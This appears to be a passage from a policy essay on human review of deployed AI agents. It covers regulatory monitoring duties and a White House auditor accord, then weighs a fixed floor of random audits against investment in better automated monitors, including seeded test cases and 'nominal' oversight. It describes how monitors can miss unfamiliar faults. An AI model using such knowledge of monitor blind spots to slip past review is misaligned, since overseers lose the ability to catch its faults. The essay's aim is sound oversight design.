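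Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release, throughout their lifetime. The plan must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of cases for people to read. A provider could therefore include such a minimum in its plan or rely mainly on automated measurements.

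Other rules concentrate on outside evaluation and reporting. Charnock and colleagues describe three of them:

- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models.
- California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
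- Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also accepted deadlines under a White House accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

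Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The announced terms do not set a minimum amount of human review. The standards due in January could still include one, and so could a developer's published framework in Illinois. An auditor could then check a number instead of judging whether human review was adequate. Most organisations that use agents are not among these developers, so their minimum will usually have to come from their own policy or a contract with a customer.

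### The case against a fixed floor

One objection to the audit budget is that the money could do more good if spent on better monitors. In the example deployment, 55 ordinary random audits a week take 26 weeks on average to find a fault that spoils 20 sessions a week. Suppose a better monitor flagged just one of those 20 sessions each week. Reviewers read every flagged session and have a 70% chance of spotting the fault in a faulty one, so they would find it in about a week and a half, faster than any affordable number of random audits could.

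This argument is good for faults that engineers know how to look for, but an improved monitor may be no better than the old one at noticing unfamiliar kinds of problem. The organisation should therefore be willing to move money from audits above the floor to monitoring, while keeping the floor. Engineers could justify a lower floor by showing that the new monitor catches seeded cases that someone else made and that they did not see while building it.

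Another objection is that a fixed floor can produce audits that nobody uses. Reviewers could fill in 75 forms a week and keep the completion rate at 100%, even if the forms were only stored. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when it looks like supervision but the people involved lack the information or power to act. A floor can make this worse, because managers may treat the minimum as proof that review is adequate and stop asking what reviewers have noticed.

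Audits can be useful even in a quiet period if reviewers record more than serious problems. The chemical company in the study by Bergman and colleagues kept separate records of near misses and of "learning events", which staff could report voluntarily if others might learn from them. An auditor could similarly note an unclear instruction, a permission that an agent did not need, or an action that would have caused harm with a different customer. These notes should stay separate from findings, so that many small observations do not look like a rise in serious problems.

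Each quarter, the organisation could count how many of these notes led to a change in instructions, permissions or the monitor. If none did, it should read a sample of them before deciding on the budget. The reviewers may have had nothing useful to report, or they may have reported the same unnecessary permission for months without anyone removing it.
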